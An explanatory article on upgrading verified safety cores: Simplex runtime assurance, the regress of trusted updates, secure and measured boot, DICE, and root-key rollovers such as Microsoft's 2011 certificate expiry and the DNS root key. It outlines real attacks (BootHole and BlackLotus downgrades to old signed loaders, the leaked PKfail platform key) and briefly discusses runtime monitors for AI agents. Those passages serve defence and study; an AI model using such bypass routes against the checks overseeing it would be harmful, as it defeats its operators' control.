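# Upgrading a verified safety core and the regress of trusted updates

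## The safety core and why changing it raises a regress

A safety core is a small, trusted part of a computer system that checks a much larger, unverified part and can overrule it. Engineers use safety cores in aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants, where the best control software is often too complicated to prove safe, and a program simple enough to prove safe would perform poorly in everyday use. Runtime assurance means running the unverified component under a verified monitor that can switch to a safe fallback. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s and Sha described again in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the whole keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

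The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the unverified part, so that part can change as often as anyone likes. Changing the core is harder because whatever approves a new core must also be trustworthy, and may itself need replacing one day.

### How the Simplex architecture works

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot prove anything about. They let the fast program work on the list only through a small verified object, which can rearrange items but cannot add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, a check goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program does the sorting. The output is therefore correctly sorted whatever the fast program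 does. Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

Control systems are harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable (and so admissible) states from then on. A decision module watches the state and hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the recoverable set. A common way to set the trigger is to shrink that set by the furthest the state could move in one control period.

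A car is heading for a wall. Its top speed is 20 metres a second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared. At top speed it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the module must brake once the wall is 27 metres away or less. A car at top speed 10 metres from the wall has not hit anything, and its state is admissible, but no controller can prevent the crash.

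The untrusted part can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, fitted less than two years earlier, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In the Boeing 777, both parts are software. A sophisticated controller written for that aircraft is paired with a secondary one built on control laws from the older 747. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft inside the envelope in which the secondary one is stable.

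The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, uses a small model that shows why a simple fallback can be more reliable than a majority vote among three versions of the complicated program. The model gives the probability that software works for a time t as e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E the effort spent on it and k a constant. Applying this to a component that fails on average once in ten years gives it a 22% chance of surviving fifteen years. Three such components under a majority vote have only a 13% chance, since by then at least two have probably failed. One component plus a fallback a tenth as complex has an 89% chance that at least one of them still works. If the three versions have to share a single budget, they are less reliable even after one year, at 83% compared with 90% for a single component given the whole budget.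 The gap between 13% and 89% is wide, although the 89% generously assumes independent failures and a switch that never breaks, and it includes cases where only the fallback works and delivers just the safety-critical minimum.

### What "verified" covers

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, such as "brake whenever the wall is 27 metres away or less". It doesn't have to include how the program does it.

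A formal proof is a mathematical argument that explicitly justifies every step. Applied to software, it shows that a program satisfies its specification. Because no step depends on a reader's intuition, a fairly small program can check the proof.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes hardware and firmware (low-level software built into a device) as well as ordinary software. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers, adds that the guarantee depends on administrators entering the right settings.

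The trusted computing base is usually bigger than the core. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either of them can void the guarantee even though the proof is still correct. Sha says that, beyond the simple program itself, engineers must establish that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it keeps working under the faults they have planned for. One of his remedies is to put the safety controller on its own configurable chip, out of the operating system's reach.

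A design can also change which parts of the trusted base need to be verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback controller with run-time checks, which must still be verified themselves. In one of its case studies, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands but provably never caused a collision.

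### The core stays fixed so that the rest can change

Simplex began as a way to make upgrades safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated equipment because people were afraid to change it. Ordinary redundancy did not help because of what they called the upgrade paradox. When identical computers vote, an upgraded minority has no effect because the others outvote it, while an upgraded majority exposes the plant to any bug in the new version. Simplex solves this with a fixed safety controller. The team demonstrated it with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited audiences to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, the audience could make the balancing better than the baseline but never worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues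 (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same method to a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes, and the verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. They also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. Avoiding repeated verification is appealing for machine learning, where the primary controller changes with every round of training. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, with Simplex as its runtime layer.

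It is less clear how far the design carries over to software agents built on language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the adaptation as an open question, because such agents fail through lapses in probabilistic reasoning rather than through hardware faults or explicit logic errors. Defining a recoverable set for these agents is probably a more basic difficulty. The car has one because distance and speed describe its situation well enough, but it is hard to say what the corresponding quantities would be for an agent that writes code and sends email.

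### Why a core may still have to change

The first reason to change the core is that it may have a flaw. A proof compares two descriptions, for example a specification and the source code, so a bug can exist at a level the proof doesn't cover, such as the compiled program. The specification can also be wrong, in which case the core will reliably do the wrong thing.

New hardware can do just as much damage. If the car is fitted with brakes that decelerate it at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. The old core still starts braking 27 metres from the wall, so the car hits it at about 12 metres a second. The code and its proof are unchanged, but the proof assumed the original brakes. Wear has the same effect, since a physical fault changes how the system responds to commands.

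Cryptographic methods also weaken with age, which matters for any core that uses them to recognise its own updates. Such a core relies mainly on two tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. NIST's *hash function* entry specifies that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or a file that matches a hash chosen in advance, so the hash works as a fingerprint for the file.

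A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *digital signature* entry adds that the signer cannot later deny having signed.

Both tools rest on problems that are hard for today's computers. The Federal Register (2023) announced a revised US signature standard that keeps one older method, the Digital Signature Algorithm, only for verifying existing signatures. NIST did not expect even the methods in the new standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and left their replacements to later standards. A core that accepts only a retired kind of signature needs a change to the part that checks whether changes are legitimate.

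Finally, the guarded system can outgrow the core. The 777's advanced controller should keep the plane in states where the 747's control laws could take over, so the old laws limit what the new ones may do. In Simplex designs generally, the complex part may only enter states from which the simple part can recover. If the car's top speed rises to 40 metres a second, the stopping distance at top speed goes from 25 metres to 100, so the 27-metre rule is useless. Sha's sorting system also gives a reason to change the core, since replacing the slow program with a faster *verified* one raises the guaranteed minimum speed. Zheng and colleagues expect such changes, and want the specifications at the boundary between learned and symbolic parts to carry version numbers and to develop along with the model, its training data and the setting in which it operates.

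### The regress

The Orange Book glossary says that a security kernel, the part of a trusted computing base that controls all access, must be protected from modification and verifiable as correct. Read strictly, the ban on modification would prevent anyone from fixing a kernel that turned out to be incorrect. Most designs therefore allow some modifications, so something has to decide which ones to allow.

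1. People trust version 1 of the core, perhaps because they wrote it, read it and proved it.
2. Version 1 contains an approval rule. It applies the rule to a proposed version 2 and accepts it.
3. Trust in version 2 now rests on version 1 having applied the rule correctly, and on the rule letting through only good cores.
4. Version 2 takes over and judges version 3. If version 1 let a flaw through, the flawed core is now the judge.
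5. One day the approval rule itself needs changing. If the old rule approves the new one, the new rule inherits whatever was wrong with the old. If a separate rule governs changes to rules, that rule may need changing too.

Steps 1 to 4 are uncomfortable, but they involve a finite chain that runs back to a version somebody installed. Errors still accumulate along that chain. If each approval had an independent 1% chance of admitting a fatal flaw, a core would have only about a 60% chance of getting through fifty upgrades without one. Step 5 creates the actual regress because it has no stopping point.

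The Orange Book glossary describes an ordinary security proof that works by induction. If the system starts in a secure state, and every permitted step leads from a secure state to a secure state, then the system is always secure. This argument works because the definition of "secure" and the list of permitted steps stay fixed while the system runs. A core that can replace its own approval rule can change the list of permitted steps, which the proof assumes is fixed.

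The Simplex literature approaches this problem but does not resolve it. Sha and colleagues required in 1995 that the architecture be able to evolve along with the applications it protects, and they described how to swap a component. The new unit receives live data while the old one stays in control, and the upgrade manager waits for the new unit's output to settle before control passes to it. But the upgrade managers are also replaceable units, and it remains open how to justify trusting a new one. Watching the output is a reasonable test for a controller backed by a safety unit that can catch its mistakes. The safety unit itself has no backup, and a faulty one may appear to work for months because nothing has gone wrong yet.

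There are three places to stop. One is a base that nobody can change, for instance code in read-only memory that holds the approval rule for good. This ends the regress by fiat, and any mistake in the base is permanent. (Extend the base to the whole core and the result is the case for never changing the core at all.)

Another option is for the core to accept whatever an outside authority approves, whether that authority is a group of people or the holders of certain keys. Mistakes can then be repaired, but the guarantee is only as good as those people and how well they protect the keys. Because people retire and keys leak, the authority needs rules for replacing both, so the regress continues in an institution instead of a machine. That may be an improvement, since people in an institution can notice problems that no one wrote a rule for.

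The last option is a core that justifies its own successor, accepting a new version only with a proof that the version is good. This is the most attractive option for a system that has to keep improving without human involvement. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove, in general, that everything an equally strong successor proves is true.

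Real designs mix these approaches. For example, a device may keep one public key in unchangeable memory and let whoever holds the matching secret key change everything else.

### Three questions about a new core

"Can we trust version 2?" runs together three questions that need different tools.

A new core is authentic if it came from the people entitled to issue it and arrived unaltered. Hashes and signatures check this, but they don't measure the core's quality. A correctly signed core can still contain bugs, and a thief with the signing key can make any core pass the check.

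Verification checks whether a core is correct against its specification or, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, whether the engineers built the system right. Testing gives partial answers and formal proof gives the strongest ones, but proofs need upkeep. The maintainers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, have to repair the proof when they change the code it covers. A correct core may still not be authentic, since a stranger could submit a flawless one.

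In validation, engineers check whether the specification is the right one, and so whether they built the right system. Suppose the car's new core arrives properly signed, with a valid proof that it always stops before the wall, but the specification doesn't say that it should also avoid the cyclist behind it. A person has to notice that omission, because the signature and the proof both take the specification as given.

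## How secure boot and measured boot pass trust from one stage to the next

The regress appears in a small form every time a computer starts. Someone could have altered the stored operating system, so an earlier program has to check it, and that program may need checking too. Engineers end the series with a root of trust, a component or key that the rest of the system relies on without checking. NIST's *roots of trust* entry includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

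### Secure boot

In secure boot, each stage runs the next one only if the next one has a valid signature. The root of trust is a short program in read-only memory (ROM) and a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip.

1. At power-on, the processor starts running the code in ROM.
2. This code copies the first loader, a small program that loads a larger one, from storage into memory. It hashes the copy and uses the public key to check the signature on the hash.
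3. If the signature is valid, the ROM code hands control to the loader. If not, the device stops or tries a backup copy.
4. The first loader checks and starts a second loader in the same way. The second loader checks and starts the kernel, the central program of the operating system.

To save space, the chip may hold only a hash of the public key. The full key arrives with the loader, and the ROM code checks it against the stored hash before using it. Windows PCs work similarly. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the firmware checks the boot loader, which checks and starts Windows, and a hierarchy of keys controls which certificates the firmware accepts.

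Suppose the safety core is part of the kernel. To replace it, an engineer writes a new signed kernel to storage and restarts the machine. The second loader checks the new kernel, so the old core plays no part in accepting it. This improves on a design in which each version checks the next, because a flawed version 2 never checks version 3, as long as it can't alter the loaders or block the installation. The chain of checks now runs through the boot stages instead of the versions. The second loader checks the core, the first loader checks the second, the ROM code checks the first, and nothing checks the ROM code.

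Each stage has to trust the previous one. The kernel can't usefully inspect the loader, because the loader ran first with full control of the machine and could have altered the inspection code. So the kernel's security depends on the loader being genuine, checking the whole kernel, and leaving the hardware in a safe state, for instance with the debugging ports closed. The loader must also run the same copy it checked. If it checks a file in storage and then reads the file again to run it, an attacker can swap the file in between. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, therefore call it crucial to run the copy already in memory.

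*PA-Boot* (2022) describes a gap in machines with several processors, where secure boot checks the software but does not authenticate the processors. Someone in the hardware supply chain could therefore replace a processor and bypass the checks. The paper proposes a protocol to authenticate the processors, with a machine-checked proof of about 7,100 lines.

Unless the device keeps something like a version counter, secure boot will also run an old version with a known flaw, since its signature is still valid.

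### Measured boot

In measured boot, a stage doesn't judge the next one at all. As *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, it only records the next stage's hash in a trusted place, so that someone can check later what ran. On many computers that place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip with a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of the registers used for boot. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then computes

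PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The register typically starts at zero when the machine resets.

As a toy example, suppose the register holds two digits, and extending it means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the component's measurement and keeping the last two digits. The first loader's measurement is 12, the second loader's is 45 and the kernel's is 83.

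| Boot sequence | After first stage | After second stage | After third stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| Second loader updated, now measures 51 | 12 | 35 | 28 |
| Original components, loaders swapped | 45 | 27 | 72 |

Changing one stage changes the final value, even though the kernel is the same. Swapping the loaders changes it too, because each step starts from the previous step's result. If the register just added up the measurements, both orders would give 40. Order matters for security because a program that runs before the kernel can tamper with it, while one that runs afterwards may be able to do far less.

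The first loader measures the second before running it, so a malicious second loader can't avoid leaving a record. It can try to repair the record afterwards, which is easy in the toy version. If the register holds 28, extending it with a measurement of 90 brings it back to 86. With a real 256-bit hash function, finding an input that produces a chosen value would take about 2^256 attempts. The only practical way to clear the entry is to reset the machine, which also restarts the boot. This protection depends on the first code that takes a measurement, because nothing measured that code before it ran.

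### Attestation

Remote attestation lets a distant computer, the verifier, check what software a device has started. The verifier sends a random number so that the device can't reply with an old report. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, and the device adds a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the extend steps from the log. If its result matches the signed value, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can compare each entry with a list of versions it accepts. This lets it detect an outdated version even when its signature is valid. Tao and colleagues give the example of a customer about to send sensitive data to machine-learning accelerators in the cloud.

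Like any signature check, secure boot and attestation establish which code started, not whether the code is good. If a flawed core is on the verifier's list, the verifier will approve it every time, so the car with the weaker brakes would still produce the expected measurements. The measurements are also taken when the code loads, so the register's value doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running core through a bug.

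### Sealing a secret, and what an update does to it

A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM releases it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Suppose a disk-encryption key is sealed to the value 86 in the toy example. On a normal start, the register reaches 86 and the TPM releases the key. Then the manufacturer issues a correctly signed update to the second loader. After the restart, the register holds 28, so the TPM doesn't release the key and the disk stays locked.

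The usual way to avoid this is to reseal the key before restarting. While the register still reads 86, the old software retrieves the key from the TPM. It already has the new loader's hash, so it can calculate that the register will read 28 after the next boot, and it reseals the key to that value. If nobody does this in time, the owner has to go back to the old loader or use a spare copy of the key.

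Resealing brings back each version's dependence on the one before it. The old software decides which successor will receive the secret, so an attacker who controls the old software can choose a malicious successor or read the secret directly. A machine may therefore accept a new core because the loader below approved it, but still rely on the old core to pass on its secrets.

Designers can avoid resealing by tying the secret to whoever signed the software instead of to one exact hash. The secret then remains available after any update with the right signature, but its safety depends on the signing key. This is probably partly why Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification for the scheme described next, advises that its form of sealing works well only with some kind of verified boot.

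### DICE makes the device's identity depend on its software

Many cheap devices have no room or budget for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is an industry standard that gives them measured boot with much less hardware. Each device receives its own secret during manufacture. The DICE engine, a small program usually in ROM, runs first and is the only code that can read this secret.

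The engine checks the signature on the next layer of firmware, called L0. It then computes a new secret,

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(L0))

where UDS is the unique device secret, CDI stands for compound device identifier, and HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can compute without knowing the key. The engine cuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and passes the CDI to L0.

L0 derives a key pair from the CDI to serve as the device's long-term identity, and the manufacturer certifies the public key. L0 then derives a second pair, the alias keys, from the CDI and the hash of the next layer, L1, and signs a certificate for them with the long-term private key. An outsider can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the device and then to the specific version of L1.

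The keys are derived from the measurements, so the measurements don't have to be stored in a register. Firmware with a different hash gets different keys, which prevents a device running a stale or compromised version from passing as one running a good version.

The effect of an update therefore depends on which layer changes. If engineers update L1, the device gets new alias keys at its next start and L0 signs a new certificate for them, but the device's long-term identity stays the same. If they update L0, the CDI and the long-term keys change, and the manufacturer's certificate no longer matches. Tao and colleagues warn that issuing new certificates may mean recalling devices. They also report that in most deployments L0 is meant to stay unchanged for the life of the device. L0 can be changed, but doing so is expensive enough that it is nearly fixed in practice, so a safety core that engineers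 expect to revise would be better placed in a later layer.

### What a verified boot program still relies on

These early layers are good candidates for formal proof because faults in them are so hard to fix. Tao and colleagues built DICE⋆, a verified implementation of the engine and L0. They wrote it in a form of F⋆, a language that lets programmers state and prove properties of their code, and generated C code from it. They proved that the program computes the right keys and certificates and is free of memory errors. They also proved that its sequence of instructions and memory accesses doesn't depend on the secrets, so an attacker can't work out the secrets from timing or cache behaviour.

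One of the proofs shows that L0 can never write two different certificates as the same string of bytes. Without this property, an attacker might install malicious L1 firmware and obtain a certificate that appears to describe a genuine version.

The team compared DICE⋆ with a hand-written, unverified version on a small commercial microcontroller.

| | DICE engine | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F⋆ code, including specifications and proofs | 533 lines | 24,241 lines |
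| Generated C code | 205 lines | 5,051 lines |
| Boot time, unverified | 786 ms | 313 ms |
| Boot time, verified | 689 ms | 208 ms |
| Program size, unverified | 72 KB | 92 KB |
| Program size, verified | 68 KB | 92 KB |

The DICE⋆ engine is faster because it uses a quicker signature method than the other version, not because it was verified. In L0, the gain came from a certificate library written specially for the job. The figures support the conclusion that verification did not make the code slower or larger here. The effort went into writing the proofs, and about two-thirds of the F⋆ code for L0 deals with certificate formats.

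The proof covers the program only as far as the generated C code. Beyond that, Tao and colleagues trust the verification tools, the C compiler (unless a manufacturer uses a verified one) and the manufacturer's promise to certify only genuine devices. They also trust 38 lines of assembly and 815 lines of C written for the particular chip, about four times as much code as the verified engine.

One function in that code is meant to disable access to the device secret. The proof shows that the engine always calls this function before control passes to L0. On the test chip, however, the function is empty because the chip has no explicit mechanism for disabling access, so the unverified bootloader has to ensure that access is disabled. The proof is still valid, but on this chip it does not cover the code that protects the most important secret.

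The team also excluded some attacks from the start, including supply-chain tampering and physically disturbing the chip to cause errors. *PA-Boot* addresses supply-chain tampering, but for larger multiprocessor machines.

### Separate roots of trust for update, detection and recovery

A device that only blocks bad code may be unable to start. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft written for NIST, addresses this with separate roots of trust for update, detection and recovery. The first checks the signatures on new firmware, the second detects corruption in firmware or critical settings, and the third restores them to a good state. Each root can start its own chain of trust, and a device too simple to have its own roots can rely on another device that has them.

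NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* announced the final firmware guidelines in May 2018. They still appear to be the current edition, and OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open firmware specification, builds on them.

Recovery can undo a security fix. If the device's policy is to restore the version that attackers have just broken, they can break it again. The draft warns of this cycle of attack and recovery.

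Regenscheid also distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. The manufacturer's signature usually shows that an update is authentic, while the owner usually authorises its installation. For a safety core, this divides update authority between the manufacturer, who can issue a new core, and the owner, who may decline it.

The draft allows the root of trust for update to change, but the root must keep working, or be recoverable at the next restart, even if the power fails halfway through the change. The replacement must pass an authenticated update, meaning that the existing root, or a chain starting from it, approves the new one. This self-approval creates the regress. Alternatively, the draft lets a person at the machine authorize the change, for example by pressing a physical button, which malicious software cannot imitate. The device can then recover when its own checking code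 or keys have failed, but anyone who can reach the button can also bypass that check.

Nobody can change a root stored in ROM, even to fix a bug or replace an outdated signature method. The store of public keys can also be either fixed or updatable. If the manufacturer can update the store, it can recover from the theft of a signing key, but attackers may find the store easier to tamper with. If the store is fixed, Regenscheid advises designing the device to withstand disclosure of the signing keys.

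## Replacing and revoking root keys

Root keys have to change eventually, because keys leak and signature methods weaken. If a device's key store is updatable, the usual approach is to let the old key approve the new one. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain-name registry, divides one such replacement into generating the new key, publishing it in advance, switching to it and revoking the old one. Most systems follow much the same pattern:

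1. The operator introduces the new public key by signing it with the old secret key and sending it to every device.
2. During an overlap, devices trust both keys while the slower ones catch up.
3. The operator switches to signing with the new key alone.
4. The operator revokes the old key, so that devices stop trusting it.

The length of the overlap is a compromise. A device that misses it can't verify anything signed after the switch, but as long as devices trust the old key, anyone who steals it can sign data that they will accept. In 2026, two of the most widely used root keys in the world went through this procedure, one in PC firmware and the other at the root of the internet's Domain Name System.

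### Who can change the keys in a PC

A certificate is a public key with a signed statement of whose key it is. PC firmware that follows UEFI, the standard that defines Secure Boot, keeps certificates and hashes in four places.

| Store | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Platform key (PK), usually the manufacturer's | Approves changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys (KEK), Microsoft's and often the manufacturer's | Approve changes to the two lists below |
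| Allowed list (DB) | Identifies software that may run before the operating system |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Identifies software that may not run, even if the DB would allow it |

To make PCs accept boot loaders signed with a new key, Microsoft uses its key exchange key to sign an addition to the DB, and the firmware checks that signature before changing the list. Replacing the key exchange key is harder. As Microsoft explains, the platform key authorises that change, so Microsoft needs a signature from each PC manufacturer.

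The hierarchy removes part of the regress, since someone who steals a key exchange key can't use it to approve its successor. The thief can still do a lot of damage, because any holder of a key exchange key can edit both lists. Only the firmware and whoever controls it sit above the platform key.

In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported a failure at this top level, which it named PKfail. Manufacturers had shipped hundreds of PC and server models without replacing the test platform key from American Megatrends, a firmware supplier. The key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the secret key had leaked. Anyone with that secret key and administrator access to one of these machines could add their own key exchange key and use it to put malicious software on the allowed list. Secure Boot would still appear to be switched on, and every signature would be valid.

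### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Windows PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8, according to Microsoft, so nearly all of these PCs needed new ones at about the same time.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date in 2026 | What it approves | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | June 24 | Changes to the DB and DBX | One 2023 certificate |
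| Microsoft UEFI CA | June 27 | Other companies' boot loaders and add-in card firmware | Two 2023 certificates, one for each purpose |
| Windows Production PCA | October 19 | The Windows boot loader | One 2023 certificate |

Splitting the middle certificate lets an owner accept the firmware on a graphics card, for example, without accepting every boot loader Microsoft has signed for other companies.

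A PC that doesn't get the new certificates still starts and still installs ordinary Windows updates. But according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it no longer gets updates to the Windows boot manager, new revocations, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the boot chain. Its protection therefore declines as attackers find new flaws. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state" and warns that newer operating systems or hardware may eventually fail to load.

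Microsoft introduced the new certificates gradually. It groups PCs by firmware version, and a group qualifies for automatic updates once enough of its members have updated successfully. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026) reported that Microsoft greatly expanded the eligible groups just before the first deadline. On each PC, a scheduled task adds the new Windows certificate to the DB. According to Microsoft, the task adds the certificates for other companies' software only if the old one is present, which preserves an owner's earlier decision not to trust that software.

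The key exchange key seems to have been a weak point. In an online question session hosted by Poulsen (2026), an administrator described PC models that accepted changes to both lists but refused the new key exchange key. Another participant replied that those machines would get no future revocations unless that key was updated, perhaps through a signed update from the vendor. If the vendor has gone out of business or lost its platform key, there may be nobody left to sign one.

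Public evidence about the results is thin. Microsoft told Windows Latest that most PCs had received the certificates (*Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs*, 2026), but Microsoft's rollout log (2026) contains no deployment figures. By July 10 the company had paused the update on PCs with known problems. Some of these PCs needed firmware that their manufacturers had not yet released, and older models may never receive it. Some HP machines had stopped at the recovery screen for BitLocker, Windows' disk-encryption system, and failed to install the certificates properly.

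Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports figures that an administrator of about 3,700 Dell and Lenovo machines gave at a question session in July. Roughly 500 machines had failed to accept the management setting that starts the update. Of about 2,800 processed so far, around 30, or about 1%, had prompted for a BitLocker recovery key. His organisation had kept copies of the keys, so the harm was limited to staff time. The rate may not be typical, because it comes from one fleet and he had come to the session because he had a problem.

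### Old boot loaders keep their valid signatures

In July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. GRUB read its settings from an unsigned file, and a malformed entry could give an attacker control before the operating system started. Developers released fixed versions, but an attacker with administrator access could still install an old, validly signed copy of GRUB on an up-to-date machine.

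To close the hole, Microsoft had to add many old loaders to the revoked list, because each Linux distribution had built its own. According to the developers of shim, a small Microsoft-signed loader that checks GRUB, the response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the list. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PC firmware typically sets aside for revocations, so three incidents of this size would nearly fill the space.

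BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling by late 2022, used the same weakness on Windows. It installed an outdated Windows boot manager with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. When the security firm ESET analysed BlackLotus in March 2023, the malware still worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines because Microsoft had not revoked the outdated boot managers.

Microsoft released the revocations in May 2023 but left them off by default, because recovery drives, backups and installation discs contained the same flawed boot managers and would have stopped working on any PC that revoked them. Its most thorough measure revokes the whole 2011 Windows certificate, which blocks every boot manager signed under it. Before a PC applies this measure, it must have the 2023 certificate and a boot manager signed under that certificate, or it won't start.

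After BootHole, Linux developers and Microsoft addressed the shortage of space with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each component carries a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a serious security flaw. The machine stores the lowest generation it will accept for each component. If every flawed GRUB build is generation 1 and every fixed build is generation 2, raising the minimum for GRUB to 2 blocks all the flawed builds with one short entry.

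The timing of revocation is still a problem. In August 2024 a Windows update raised these minimums, and some PCs that could start either Windows or Linux then refused to start Linux. Microsoft had meant to skip such machines, but its check missed some of them. A flawed safety core would raise the same problem. Each device would accept the core's signature until it received the revocation, but a device that revoked the core before it had a working replacement might have nothing to run.

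### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. DNSSEC, its security extension, adds signatures to the answers. Each zone authenticates the keys of the zones directly below it, so .org authenticates the key for example.org and the root authenticates the key for .org. No zone is above the root, so the servers that look up names for users, called resolvers, need to have the root's public key in advance. ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the root, uses the matching private key only at formal ceremonies that require a quorum of trusted people.

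Resolvers can add a new root key through the procedure defined in RFC 5011. When a resolver receives a root key list that includes a new key and is validly signed by a key it already trusts, it starts a timer. If the new key is still listed after 30 days, the resolver accepts it. If a validly signed list arrives without the new key before then, the resolver drops that key. The delay gives ICANN a chance to respond if a thief has used the old key to introduce a key of their own.

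ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018, a year late. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that resolvers sent contradictory signals before the original date, and some reported keys that ICANN had never used. ICANN waited while engineers investigated, and it contacted software developers who had not added the new key. After the replacement, ICANN planned to change keys every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. It generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that protected it. The 2017 key therefore stayed in use for eight years.

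| Date | Step in the second replacement |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | ICANN publishes the new key on a website |
| January 11, 2025 | The new key appears in the root's key list |
| February 10, 2025 | The 30 days end, and most resolvers that send signals accept it |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key starts signing the list |
| January 11, 2027 | Date set for revoking the old key |

The overlap before the switch lasted 21 months, although the automatic procedure needs only one month. Some resolvers don't use that procedure and depend on an administrator or a software release, which can take years.

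It was surprisingly difficult to find out which resolvers were ready. Some resolvers include the identifiers of their trusted keys in the queries they send to the root. Wessels and Arends used these queries to find that more than 95% of such resolvers had the new key after about 500 days, and that adoption had followed almost the same curve as in the first replacement. However, this measure counts resolvers rather than users, and one resolver may serve a single laptop while another serves millions of people. About 3.5% of the resolvers still trusted the first root key, which ICANN revoked in 2019.

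Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, tried to count users instead. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes a test in which online advertisements make users' devices look up specially constructed names. A resolver that supports the test answers or returns an error depending on which keys it trusts. In April 2026, slightly fewer than half of the users whose resolvers seemed to support the test also seemed to have the new key. Huston thought this improbable. An error prompts software to try another resolver, which may not support the test, so the result can reflect more than one resolver. He concluded that the share of users with the new key is unknown.

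The switch itself seems to have caused little disruption. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on October 15 that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported isolated problems, including with mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux and an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key.

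### Keys fixed in hardware

A root key in a chip's permanent memory can't be replaced, but the manufacturer can include spare keys. Chips store this kind of data in fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A typical design uses fuses to store a hash of a table of public keys and one revocation bit for each key.

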